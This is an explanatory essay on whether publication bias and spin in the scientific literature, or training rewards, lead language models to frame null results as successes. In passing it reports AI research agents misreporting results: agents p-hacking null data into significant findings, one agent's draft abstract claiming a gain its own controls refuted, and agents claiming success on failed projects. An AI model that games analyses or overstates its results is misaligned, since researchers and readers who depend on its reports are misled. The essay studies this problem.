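# Publication bias in the scientific literature as a source of positive-result framing in language models

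## What positive-result framing is, and two explanations for it

Positive-result framing is the tendency of some language models to write up research results as successes regardless of what the data show. Researchers now use these models to analyse data, run experiments and draft papers, and the drafts sometimes present weak results as strong ones. Language models learn to produce text from a very large body of existing text, so one explanation is that they learned this tendency from the scientific literature, where positive findings dominate. Another is that training, automated reviewers and users favour positive results.

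An invented example shows how little the wording has to change. Suppose a new method for sorting images gets 71.2% of the test cases right, and the existing method, the baseline, gets 70.9%. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to +1.4 points. (Researchers compute such an interval by a procedure that would capture the true difference in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the test.) A plain write-up could read:

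> The new method scored 71.2% and the baseline 70.9%. This difference (95% interval −0.8 to +1.4 points) does not show that the new method is better.

A spun one could read:

> The new method outperforms a strong baseline, reaching 71.2% accuracy and confirming the promise of the approach.

The spun sentence omits the interval and presents a gap that chance could easily produce as a win. Its numbers are accurate, so a reader who checks 71.2% against the results table will find nothing wrong.

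The plain sentence also does not imply that the two methods are equal. The true difference could be anything from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.4. If a gain of one point would matter in practice, the test was too small to rule it out. But if only differences of two points or more would matter, the test has mostly ruled them out.

### Terms from research and publishing

A null result, like the one in the invented example, does not show the effect researchers were looking for. Null results differ in how informative they are, and Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts them by cause: a sound experiment that found nothing, a flawed method, or a case where it is impossible to tell which of the two was responsible.

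Publication bias is the tendency for studies with positive or statistically significant results to be published more often than studies without them. Much of the filtering happens before submission, because researchers often do not write up their null results. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal called these unpublished results the "file drawer". Lee cites counts in which more than 80% of published results are positive.

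Spin is wording that makes a result look more favourable than the data support. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports*, a systematic review, uses a definition from earlier work by Boutron and colleagues, who counted reporting strategies as spin "from whatever motive" authors used them. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) likewise allows that spin may result from intent or negligence. The term can therefore be applied to a language model without settling whether the model meant to mislead.

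*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes a real case similar to the invented one. It reprints the abstract of a breast cancer trial next to a version that other researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. The trial compared how long two treatments delayed progression. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of progression in the two groups and equals 1 when they do not differ, was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 1.14. Both versions give the same figures for the main outcome, but the original concludes that treatment A was "at least as effective as comparator B", while the rewritten one has "not more effective". Reading a non-significant difference as proof of equivalence is one of the strategies listed in the cardiovascular review. Another is to shift the emphasis to a secondary outcome that did reach significance, which the breast cancer abstract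 also did to some extent. Spin can also take the milder form of favorable wording. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* gives the examples "encouraging" and "trend toward improvement", both used for non-significant results.

Significance here refers to the p-value. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. In the invented example it comes to about 0.59, while most fields ask for 0.05 or less before they call a result statistically significant. The p-value carries a guarantee, which Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, write as

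$$\Pr(p \le \alpha) \le \alpha .$$

When there is no effect, a test with the threshold α = 0.05 gives a false positive at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixed the analysis before looking at the data.

Specification search, also called p-hacking, breaks that condition. It means trying many analyses of the same data and reporting the one that looks best. Gunsilius and colleagues give the example of a minimum-wage study in which the analyst can test the effect on teenagers or on adults. Each test alone has a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the two were independent and the analyst reported whichever came out better, the rate would be 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%. With twenty independent analyses, it would be about 64%. The same problem arises when analysts look at the data before deciding which group is interesting, even if they aren't hunting for a good result.

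A registered report is a journal article designed to remove these temptations. Researchers submit their question, methods and analysis plan before they do the study. Reviewers judge those, and the journal commits to publishing the article however the results turn out (Henderson and Chambers, 2022, *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report*). Registered reports therefore give some idea of what a literature would look like if publication did not depend on results.

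### Terms from AI development

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers build a language model. In pre-training, they feed the model huge amounts of text, which produces a base model. A base model has learned only to predict text, so when given the opening of a scientific abstract, it continues the way such abstracts usually do.

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. Much of it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. The reward can come from people who rate answers, a program that checks whether a sum or a piece of code is right, or another language model acting as judge.

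An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools to run analyses or experiments and writes the report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines AI agents as systems that plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on their environment with little or no human oversight. In research, that environment is mostly files and code. The agent opens a dataset, writes a script, looks at the output, revises the script and eventually decides it has something to report.

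### Three faults that are easy to confuse

A report can claim too much because of faults that arise before the data are collected, during the analysis, or in the writing. Positive-result framing is a fault in the writing. The other two kinds of fault can contribute to it, and researchers sometimes present evidence of one kind as evidence of another.

A model may expect success too readily before the data come in. For example, it might give the new image-sorting method a 90% chance of beating the baseline when such methods win half the time. A model could make this forecasting error and still report the 0.3-point difference correctly. It could also avoid the error and misreport the difference. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) showed models the results of earlier biological experiments and asked for the probability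 that a related hypothesis would be supported. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol underestimated how often the hypotheses would be supported. However, exactly half the hypotheses in the test set were true by design. If real effects are rarer than that in ordinary laboratory screens, a model with a realistic view of biology would look too pessimistic on this test. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that a model trained on a literature full of successes must expect success everywhere. The models wrote no reports, so the study doesn't show how they would write up a null result.

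During the analysis, an agent may choose whichever of many options gives a favourable result. It might drop a difficult class of images, find that the gap has grown to two points with an interval above zero, and report that result in a sentence that could be entirely accurate. Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents simulated data with no effects in it and asked for one compelling finding. Two of the newest agents reported a significant result 54% and 88% of the time, compared with about 5% for a single analysis fixed in advance. Specification search can also hide a tendency to spin results in the writing, because an agent that has searched until it found a p-value of 0.03 doesn't need to spin it.

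When positive-result framing occurs in the writing, the result is already known and is described as better than it is. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question (2026)* describes a clear example. An AI research agent tested whether a prediction improved when it added embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode the content of a text or other object. Its planned controls included a run with the embeddings shuffled so that they carried no information. The controls changed the result as much as the real embeddings did. The agent had written a rule for this situation before it saw any results, but the abstract of its first draft presented the gain without applying the rule. After a reviewer objected, the agent restated the main result as "an increment attributable to the embeddings was not established". The reviewer had re-run the analysis and reproduced its numbers, so the fault lay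 in the interpretation. This was the only finding rated critical in the whole series of drafts, so the case provides little evidence of how common the fault is.

To measure the fault in the writing alone, an experimenter has to hold the results fixed and vary something else. In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) varied the instruction. They paired each of four summaries of study results with each of four requests, which ranged from a neutral request to an instruction to search persistently for any positive signal. They collected 30 responses to each pairing, 480 in all. A second language model judged whether each response had changed the factual conclusion or only the tone.

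One of the four summaries described a well-powered null, meaning a null result from a study large enough that it would probably have detected a real effect. Under the neutral request, the judge found no shift in conclusion or tone in the 30 responses. Under the request to look for positive signals, the conclusion still held in all 30, but the tone shifted in 90% of them. This is weaker evidence of spin than the 90% suggests, because the tone measure counts shifts in either direction. When the judge checked separately for responses that made a result look better than the data supported, it flagged only 5 of the 480.

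The same request had a different effect on an underpowered null, which comes from a study too small to settle the question. All 30 responses got the conclusion wrong, most by declaring a credible absence of effect when the study could not show whether an effect existed. In the invented example, this error would be the sentence "the two methods perform equally well". That overstates the result but is not positive-result framing, so a study that counts every misreported null as spin will overestimate how often spin occurs.

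### The corpus account and the reward account

The corpus account holds that models copy positive framing from the literature they were trained on. In its strongest form, the argument starts with a base model learning which sentences follow which. In published papers, a table of results usually leads to a claim of success, partly because many unsuccessful studies were never published and partly because authors spun many of the null results that were. A model trained on millions of such papers and asked to write one would therefore write the conclusion that papers normally have, even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

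Lee's premise is that language models "inherit the positive bias of the literature they are trained on". Lee describes the essay as conceptual, and it reports no experiment. It is mostly about the expectation of good results, not the misdescription of bad ones. Lee proposes asking models to predict the outcomes of clinical trials to see whether they predict success too often. Even if they did, this would not show that the expectation leads to the misdescription.

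How publication bias could lead a model to frame results positively depends on how the literature came to be skewed. Publication can depend on what a study found (selection on results) and, for a given finding, on how it is worded (selection on framing). If journals selected only on results, the literature would contain few null results but might describe those few honestly, and a model could learn from them how to report one. If journals also prefer null results that are worded flatteringly, the literature contains examples of positive-result framing that a model could learn from.

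The reward account is that models frame results positively because training or the task favours it. If human raters, or a language model acting as reviewer, give higher marks to reports that contain a clear success, reinforcement learning makes such reports more likely, even from a model trained on a perfectly balanced literature. A user's request can have the same effect without further training, as when the user asks for a compelling finding.

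Trehan and Chopra (2026) reached a version of this view in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, after four attempts to have agents produce machine-learning papers from start to finish. Three failed, but the agents kept reporting success, and in drafting they described the work in terms such as "the first ever paper" in its area. Trehan and Chopra believe the cause is probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. Four case studies with no comparison model cannot establish this, and Trehan and Chopra also complain that records of failed attempts are missing from the training data, which is half of the corpus account.

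The two explanations are compatible. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that a model already sometimes produces, and the model may have learned the flattering sentences from the literature. Lee also suspects that a reviewer model trained on mostly positive papers will be poor at recognising failure. If developers used such a reviewer to score drafts, the bias in its training papers would also affect the writing model's rewards. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) treats the causes as factors to be multiplied: 1.4 for a search step that finds mostly positive papers, 1.3 for a writing step that turns mixed evidence into a confident story, and 1.2 for automated reviewers that favour fluent and novel claims. The combined factor is about 2.18. Chauhan chose these values with reference to related research and did not measure them in a working system, so the calculation doesn't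 show which factor is largest.

How much each cause contributes matters because they need different fixes. If the corpus account is mainly right, developers should change what models read, for instance by adding null results and registered reports to the training text. If the reward account is mainly right, they should change how reports are scored and what users ask for. Gathering null results that researchers never wrote up would take years and the cooperation of many laboratories, whereas a developer can rewrite a scoring rule in an afternoon. Even a model trained on those null results could still learn to write that the new method "outperforms a strong baseline" if its reviewer gives that sentence a higher score.

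## How far the published record leans towards positive results

The corpus account is strongest if null results are rare in the scientific literature and authors often describe the few published ones as successes. Researchers have measured both, though rarely in the same field.

### Null results that never reach print

The largest count comes from political science. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) collected 101,475 articles published in 156 journals since 2010 and used the language model GPT-5 mini to record what each abstract reported. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% mentioned at least one significant result in the abstract, 18% mentioned at least one null result, and only 1.7% mentioned only null results. In 0.42%, the abstract claimed to rule out any effect large enough to matter, which is the most informative kind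 of null.

The team checked GPT-5 mini against people before relying on it. Two trained graduate students and the larger GPT-5 coded a sample of articles, and one of the investigators settled their disagreements without knowing who had given which answer. Measured against the settled answers, GPT-5 mini's detection rate for features that were present was about 17 percentage points higher than the students'. That figure pools everything the team coded, including research methods and countries studied, so it is only indirect evidence of how well the model recognises a null result.

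Such a high success rate could still be honest if political scientists mostly tested ideas that were true, in studies large enough to confirm them. Briggs and colleagues therefore worked out how many null results to expect. The chance that a single test gives a null result is

$$\rho = 1 - \pi\phi - (1-\pi)\alpha ,$$

where π is the share of tested effects that are real, φ is the power of the test (its chance of detecting a real effect) and α is the false-positive rate. They assumed, generously in their view, that three quarters of the effects are real, and they took a power of 0.25 from an earlier estimate for the discipline. With α = 0.05, this gives ρ = 0.80. A study with five independent tests would then find nothing in any of them about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

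Only 1.7% of abstracts report nothing but null results. Briggs and colleagues calculate that, for the figure to be this low, a study with five null results must have about a 3.8% chance of being published with any of them in its abstract. Their model sets the corresponding chance for a study with a significant result at 100%, so the ratio is about 26 to 1. Across the assumptions they consider plausible, significant results are between ten and a hundred times as likely to enter the record. The exact ratio is uncertain because nobody can observe the share of real effects, but the gap remains even when the inputs change substantially. Even if power were twice as high and half of the effects were real, about 70% of tests should come out null.

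Registered reports allow a comparison that needs fewer assumptions. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The data supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. If the registered reports showed the true mix of results, a positive result would have to be about 30 times as likely as a null one to appear in an ordinary paper.

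The 44% success rate in registered reports may be too low for psychology in general, because researchers choose whether to submit one and may prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt. Missing studies are also not the only possible explanation for the 96% rate. Specification search raises the success rate by turning null results into positive ones, even when every study is published. Scheel and colleagues suggest that registered reports reduce publication bias, inflated false-positive rates, or both.

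Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, could count the missing studies directly. They used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. The programme requires adequate statistical power, so its null results are not simply the product of small samples. Franco and colleagues traced 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, searching for papers and emailing the researchers when they found none. They sorted the experiments by how the researchers themselves described the results:

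| Result | Share of experiments | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (all or most hypotheses supported) | 41% | about 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% |
| Null (all or most hypotheses not supported) | 22% | about 20% |

Most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor. Researchers did not write up 65% of the null results, and among the experiments they did write up, Franco and colleagues found no significant link between the strength of the results and publication. Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written a paper. Fifteen believed that null results had no chance of publication, though some of them found their results interesting. Nine had moved on to other projects. The remaining two later published papers that supported their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

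Researchers may now be writing up more of their null results. In *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments*, Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2025) studied later experiments from the same programme and found that researchers still left null results unwritten, but much less often than in the earlier decade. In political science as a whole, the share of abstracts with only null results barely changed, from 1.8% in 2010–2014 to 1.7% in 2020–2024. Briggs and colleagues did find more null results in preregistered studies, for which researchers put a plan on record in advance. Of those studies' abstracts, 39% mentioned a null result and 6.3% mentioned only null results. But these researchers chose to preregister, and may have been readier to report null results anyway.

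In the survey experiments, strong results were about three times as likely as null results to be published, far below Briggs and colleagues' ratio of 26 to 1. Part of the difference is probably that researchers in the programme had competed for a place and received expensive data, so they had more reason than most to publish whatever they found. The two ratios also measure different things. Franco and colleagues checked whether a study was published at all, whereas Briggs and colleagues counted results in abstracts, so their ratio is also raised by null results that are reported in a paper but left out of its abstract.

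Omitting null results from an abstract is a fault in the writing, which makes it especially relevant to language models. Using the same assumptions, Briggs and colleagues estimate that once a study has a significant result, each of its null results has only about a 5% chance of being mentioned in the abstract. If a paper had one significant result and four null results, its abstract would mention at least one of the four about a fifth of the time. When the abstract mentions none of them, the full text gives a model an example of mixed results summarised as a success.

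### Machine learning

Many AI research agents write machine-learning papers, so that literature may be a closer guide than psychology to what they imitate. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) examined research that uses machine learning to solve partial differential equations, which describe processes such as fluid flow. In a random sample, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. The true share of abstracts mentioning only negative results could still be around 1%, but it is unlikely to be much higher.

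McGreivy and Hakim reviewed every paper they could find that compared the speed of a machine-learning method with that of a standard numerical method on fluid problems. Of 82 such papers, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. In 60 of those 76, the baseline was weak. Some papers compared a fast, rough machine-learning solution with a slow, precise standard one, although the standard method could also have run faster at lower precision. Others used an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated the comparisons from ten papers with stronger baselines, the standard method was faster in seven.

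Weak baselines lead to many claims of success in the literature, but most of these claims match the reported numbers. A model trained on such papers could learn to expect new methods to succeed, but it would not learn to misdescribe failures, because the papers contain none. Three of the papers come closer to spin, with a comparison against a stronger baseline in the main text and a weaker one in the abstract.

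McGreivy and Hakim also tried to measure how often authors leave out an unfavourable comparison. They compared the 76 papers that claimed to outperform standard methods with 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks. They argue that people who use these networks know they are slower than standard methods on these problems. In the first group, 80% of the abstracts reported relative speed or computing requirements, compared with 8% in the second. Only 12% of the papers in the second group reported either one anywhere.

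The contrast looks larger than it is, because the winning papers were included in the review for comparing speed, while the 60 others were not selected on that basis. Seven of the 60 reported relative speed somewhere, and five of those seven did so in the abstract, which is close to the rate among the winning papers. Still, a reader deciding whether to use a method would want to know that it is slower, and 53 of the 60 papers did not report this. Some of the 53 may have left it out because they focused on other properties of the technique, not to conceal it.

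The reported accuracy of machine learning in diagnosis also looks too high. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, studied papers that use machine learning to detect brain disorders. In these papers, reported accuracy falls as the number of patients rises, although a properly trained model should get better, or at least no worse, with more data. Scores vary more in small studies, so if researchers publish only the high ones, the small studies will look best. Overfitting has a similar effect. When researchers keep adjusting a model and checking it on the same test cases, the model comes to fit the quirks of those cases.

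Saidi and colleagues built both causes into a statistical model and used it to estimate what accuracy would be without them. For detecting Alzheimer's disease from brain images, they estimated a maximum accuracy of 88% (95% interval 84% to 96%). A later study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%, which is within that interval. For autism, they estimated 87% (80% to 93%), but a later study with a sample of 1,026 reached only 75%, which is below the interval, so the corrected estimate may still be too high. The falling accuracy is good evidence that something inflates the results of small studies, but weaker evidence of how much of that inflation comes from publication bias.

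Neither study covers the language-model experiments that an AI research agent is likely to run. Researchers in that area have similar reasons to report an improvement, since a new method that performs worse than its baseline is hard to present as a contribution. But the figure of 220 out of 232 comes from machine-learning research on differential equations, and the proportion could be different in other areas of machine learning.

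### Spin in the null results that do appear

It is easiest to see how authors describe a null result they cannot leave out in clinical trials. A trial usually has a primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether the treatment worked. When that outcome is not significant, an auditor can compare the result with the paper's wording.

Boutron, Dutton, Ravaud and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results*, looked for spin in reports of such trials published in 2006. About 68% of the reports had spin somewhere in the abstract, and about 58% had it in the abstract's conclusions. More than 40% had spin in at least two sections of the main text, according to Global Family Doctor's *How much spin is there with nonsignificant results?*. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* reports that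 other audits have found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts of trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the medical field.

Unlike counts of missing studies, these audits show that papers are selected for their framing, or at least that the published record looks as if they were. They don't show whether journals turn down plainly worded null results or authors spin their results before submission. Either way, the published papers would give a model the same kind of training text.

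An audit that records only whether an abstract contains any spin can put one hopeful phrase about a secondary outcome in the same category as a false claim that the treatment worked. Even at the top of the range, 29% of the abstracts had no spin, so a model trained on trial reports would have plenty of examples of null results reported plainly.

Authors also make the opposite mistake of treating a non-significant result as proof that a treatment has no benefit. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* covers 94 trial reports with 120 comparisons between treatments. For 54.2% of the comparisons, the conclusions stated that there was no treatment benefit. For another 25%, they stated that there was no significant benefit or no significant difference. Only 3 of the 94 reports mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions.

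In that sample, the conclusions for nearly four in five comparisons were that the treatment had shown no benefit or no difference, so the literature does not present every failure as a success. These conclusions were often stated too firmly, and the models that Balani and Panda tested made the same error with the underpowered null result. If the models learned this from medical papers, they were copying an error that involves no positive framing.

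All of these audits cover medicine. Machine-learning papers rarely declare a primary outcome before the experiments, so an auditor has no fixed result to judge the wording against. If a method loses on accuracy but wins on speed, the researchers can present speed as the paper's goal, and nobody outside the team can tell whether it was the original goal. Spin could be more or less common in machine learning than in clinical trials.

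### What a model reads

Scientific papers are a small part of what a general-purpose language model learns from. OLMo-7B is one of the few such models with fully documented training data. Its developers trained it on 2.46 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and scientific articles made up a little over 2% of them, according to *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*. That is still about 49 billion tokens, or some five million articles if we assume, for illustration, 10,000 tokens per article.

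The share of scientific papers in the training data varies with the model's purpose. BioMistral, for example, is a general model that developers trained further on articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, so more of its training came from the literature in which the audits found spin. Even when their overall share is low, papers may still have a large effect on a model's scientific writing, because few of the other texts show how to write an abstract.

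Training text may also include a paper's abstract but not its full text. Abstracts are usually free to read, while many full papers are behind paywalls; Briggs and colleagues got their full texts through formal agreements with publishers. A training set with many abstracts and few full papers would contain the more positive part of the literature without the null results reported in the body of the papers.

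Some kinds of scientific writing lean less towards positive results. Trial registries list clinical trials and their planned outcomes before the results are in, so a trial can appear there even if nobody writes a paper about it. Replication reports describe attempts to repeat earlier findings, and many of those attempts fail. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effect. The attempts succeeded for 151 claims (55%). Training a model on accounts of such work would give it almost as many examples of failure as of success.

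Some conferences and journals publish their peer reviews, which contain objections to overstated claims and weak baselines. Published critiques, such as the one by McGreivy and Hakim, raise the same objections to work across whole fields. Users also report bugs on software projects' public issue trackers, and some of these reports come from people who ran a paper's code and could not reproduce its results.

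Little evidence shows how much these texts offset the papers. The 2% figure for OLMo-7B does not separate replications or registered reports from other articles, and psychology had only 71 published registered reports in November 2018, when Scheel and colleagues made their comparison. Many of the critical texts also differ in form from the papers they correct. A registry entry consists largely of standard fields and a bug report is usually a short complaint, so neither is much help to a model that has to write the abstract of a failed experiment.

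Outsiders cannot make even this rough estimate for the closed models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, because their developers do not publish a full breakdown of the training text. The developers have not disclosed how many scientific papers they used, whether they had the full texts or only the abstracts, or whether they repeated scientific writing more often than ordinary web pages because they considered it better. Filters meant to remove low-quality text might also have removed issue trackers and other untidy places where people write about failure.

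Briggs and colleagues estimate that coding a paper with GPT-5 mini costs about a thousandth as much as having a research assistant do it. A language model developer could use the same method to count the positive, mixed and null abstracts in its training text, and publish the totals without releasing the text.

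## How training on that record could bias a model's framing

A model is trained to predict text, so how it words a null result depends mainly on how the null abstracts in its training text are worded. A count of those abstracts would not predict the model's wording.

During pre-training, a model reads a stretch of text and gives every possible next token a probability. Its penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain kind of results table, 60 of 100 papers continue with a claim of success and 40 with a plain statement. If we treat this as a single choice, a model that gives the claim a probability of p has an average penalty of

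$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p).$$

The penalty is 0.98 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. It is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, so the model does best by matching the papers. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) shows that, in general, the optimal solution of cross-entropy training is the true conditional distribution of the training text. *LLM Biases* (2026) proves a similar result for a finite sample, where the best predictor gives each continuation a probability equal to the fraction of times it followed the given context. Real models only approximate this optimum.

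For a research report, the relevant distribution is P(F | R, C), the probability of a framing F given the results R and the rest of the context C, such as the field and the type of document. Publication bias can distort the share of published results that are positive without distorting how those results are framed.

### Why missing studies alone do not teach spin

Suppose 1,000 studies in a field find nothing, and their authors describe 900 of them plainly and spin the other 100. Journals publish 2% of each kind, which puts 18 plain papers and 2 spun ones in print. Almost all the null results have disappeared, but 90% of those that remain are still plainly worded. (The figures in this and the following worked examples are illustrations, not measurements.)

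Bayes' rule gives the general condition. If S = 1 means that a study was published, then

$$P(F \mid R, C, S{=}1) = P(F \mid R, C)\,\frac{P(S{=}1 \mid F, R, C)}{P(S{=}1 \mid R, C)} .$$

Under selection on results, the wording makes no difference to a study's chance of publication, so the fraction equals 1 and the published papers have the same mix of framings as the full set of studies. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that this kind of independence is both necessary and sufficient for recovering the original conditional distribution from the selected data alone, without further assumptions.

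In *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, Zadrozny (2004) tested how learning methods cope with selection on their inputs. In one experiment, people under 30 were nine times as likely to enter the training sample as older people. Logistic regression, which models the conditional distribution directly, made more errors with the biased sample than with a random one, but the difference shrank as the samples grew. Naive Bayes, which makes a simplifying assumption about how the inputs are related, got worse as the biased sample grew. A language model also learns conditional probabilities directly, so it should behave more like logistic regression, but it is far more complicated, so the experiment is only a loose guide.

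A model can learn honest wording from honestly worded null papers, even though null papers are rare. But four things could still bias its framing: spin in published null papers, too few null papers to learn from, results that are missing or unclear in the model's context, and genre conventions.

### Spin in the published null papers

Suppose researchers complete 100 null studies and write up 50 with spin and 50 plainly. If journals publish 40% of the spun papers and 10% of the plain ones, 20 spun and 5 plain papers appear. Spin is then present in 80% of the published papers, and a model that reproduced this rate would spin 80% of null results, although the researchers spun only half.

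Selection on framing multiplies the odds of spin by the ratio of the publication rates for spun and plain papers, which is four in this example. More data would not reduce the bias, because with twice as many studies, journals would publish 40 spun and 10 plain papers, and the spun share would still be 80%. A better model would not reduce it either, since it would match the 80% more closely.

Spin can also enter a model's training data when journals don't select papers for their framing. If journals had published 20% of both spun and unspun papers, half of the published papers would still contain spin. Boutron and colleagues found spin in the conclusions of about 58% of trial abstracts. That figure is equally consistent with authors spinning 58% of their null results and journals having no preference, or with authors spinning 26% and journals preferring spun papers four to one.

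The effect could grow if models write the next round of papers. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proved that a model trained on a filtered public record learns the conditional distribution of that record, or the closest one it can represent. In the example, suppose a model trained on the 25 papers wrote up the next 100 null studies and spun 80 of them. At the same publication rates, journals would publish 32 spun papers and 2 plain ones, so 94% of the published null papers would contain spin. This assumes that nobody edits the drafts and that journals do not become more careful.

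### Too few null papers

Zadrozny notes that a model's estimates become less reliable where selection makes examples rare. If authors word half of their null results plainly, the share worded plainly could easily be anywhere from 30% to 70% in a sample of 25 null papers, but would probably be between 48% and 52% in a sample of 2,500.

A small sample could just as well teach a model too little spin as too much. This error produces positive framing only if the model falls back on what it learned from similar papers, most of which report successes. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) gives some reason to expect this. It predicts that language models will do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones, and that the probability of the answer will affect their performance even when the input fully determines the answer. In a test described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*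 (2025), GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely sequence of words.

A plain report of a null result is much less unusual than an unlikely string of words, so the effect on research reports should be smaller. GPT-4 is also from 2023, and current models may depend less on how common an answer is.

A model's ability to report null results depends on the number of null papers in its training data, not their share. Suppose a training set contains five million articles and 1.7% of their abstracts mention only null results, the rate in political science. That would be 85,000 abstracts, which should be more than enough for a model to learn how to write "we found no significant difference". Scarcity is a more plausible problem in a narrow field. At the same rate, 100 papers on a technique would include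 one or two null abstracts. The model could still learn plain wording from medical abstracts, but they would not show it how to present a new machine-learning method that performed worse than its baseline.

Papers written by models could make rare wording disappear from small fields. Riis gives the chance that a batch of M generated items contains no examples of a form with share p as (1 − p)^M. If we treat each abstract as one item, null-only abstracts, with a share of 1.7%, would be absent from a batch of 100 about 18% of the time, but almost never from a batch of 1,000. In Riis's model, this random loss doesn't change the expected share of any form, so it can also remove rare ways of reporting success.

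### Missing or unclear results

The argument that selection on results is harmless assumes that the model can see the results. Zadrozny makes the general point that a learner's input has to include every variable that affects selection. Without the results, a model has to average over what they might have been:

$$P(F \mid C) = \sum_R P(F \mid R, C)\,P(R \mid C).$$

In the published literature, P(R | C) is heavily skewed towards success, so publication bias can affect a model's framing even if authors never spin their results.

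In training, a model often has to predict a paper's claims before the results appear, because the abstract comes before the results section. An AI research agent normally writes its abstract after the experiments, but its context may hold the results only as a long log or a table of forty runs with no summary, and some of the output may no longer be in the context.

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, studied a similar effect with gender. The year in which someone was a child is almost unrelated to their gender, but the two are correlated among people with Wikipedia biographies because women have become more likely to be recorded over time. McMilin tested BERT and RoBERTa on sentences about a child or an adult in some year between 1801 and 2001, with the pronoun blanked out. The predicted pronouns varied with the year, although nothing in the sentences indicated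 gender, and larger versions of the models did not clearly do better. Both are early models that fill in blanks and do not write reports, but the test shows that models can learn a pattern created by selection and apply it when the input does not determine the answer.

Bayes' rule shows how much a skewed literature could matter when the results are present but unclear. The 96% success rate in ordinary psychology papers gives prior odds of 24 to 1 for a positive result. Suppose the log in the model's context is 50 times as likely after a null result as after a positive one. The odds of a positive result then fall to 24/50 = 0.48, or a probability of 0.48/1.48, about 32%. If the model chooses its framing in proportion to these odds, that is also the chance that it frames the study positively. With the 44% success rate from registered reports as the prior, that chance would be about 1.5%.

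| Strength of the data for a null reading | Positive framing with a 96% prior | Positive framing with a 44% prior |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 1 | 32% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 to 1 | 2% | 0.1% |

A clear table of results should favour one reading by far more than 50 to 1, so the prior should make little difference. When the prior outweighs the evidence, the model has mistaken a null result for a positive one. Its report will look like spin to a reader who knows the data, but the error came from misreading the results, not from how the model worded them.

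Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, showed that a model trained on coherent documents can learn to infer what kind of document it is processing and predict accordingly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model's computation approximates the answer Bayes' rule would give, without applying the rule to a written-down prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, tested models on sequences of biased coin flips and found that they often started with poor priors but updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires.

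The prior of 96% is the weakest part of the example, because the models Igoe and colleagues tested underestimated how likely biological hypotheses were to be true. The models also changed their estimates more than the evidence justified, which would make the prior matter less. However, they were estimating whether hypotheses were true, so their priors for what a paper will report could be different.

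### Genre habits

The type of document can affect a model's framing even when the results are clear. A model can infer from a title and the heading "Abstract" what kind of text comes next. Briggs and colleagues estimate that published abstracts leave out most null results when the paper also has a significant one. A model that had learned this convention perfectly would leave them out too, even with every result in its context.

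A model may also overlearn a convention. A phrase such as "outperforms a strong baseline" fits so many machine-learning abstracts that the model may use it after a table that doesn't support it. A perfect predictor would avoid this mistake, but an imperfect one incurs only a small penalty for it because training averages the penalty over all the text. If 4% of papers in a field report null results, mistakes on them add only a twenty-fourth as much to the total penalty as equally bad mistakes on the 96% that report positive results.

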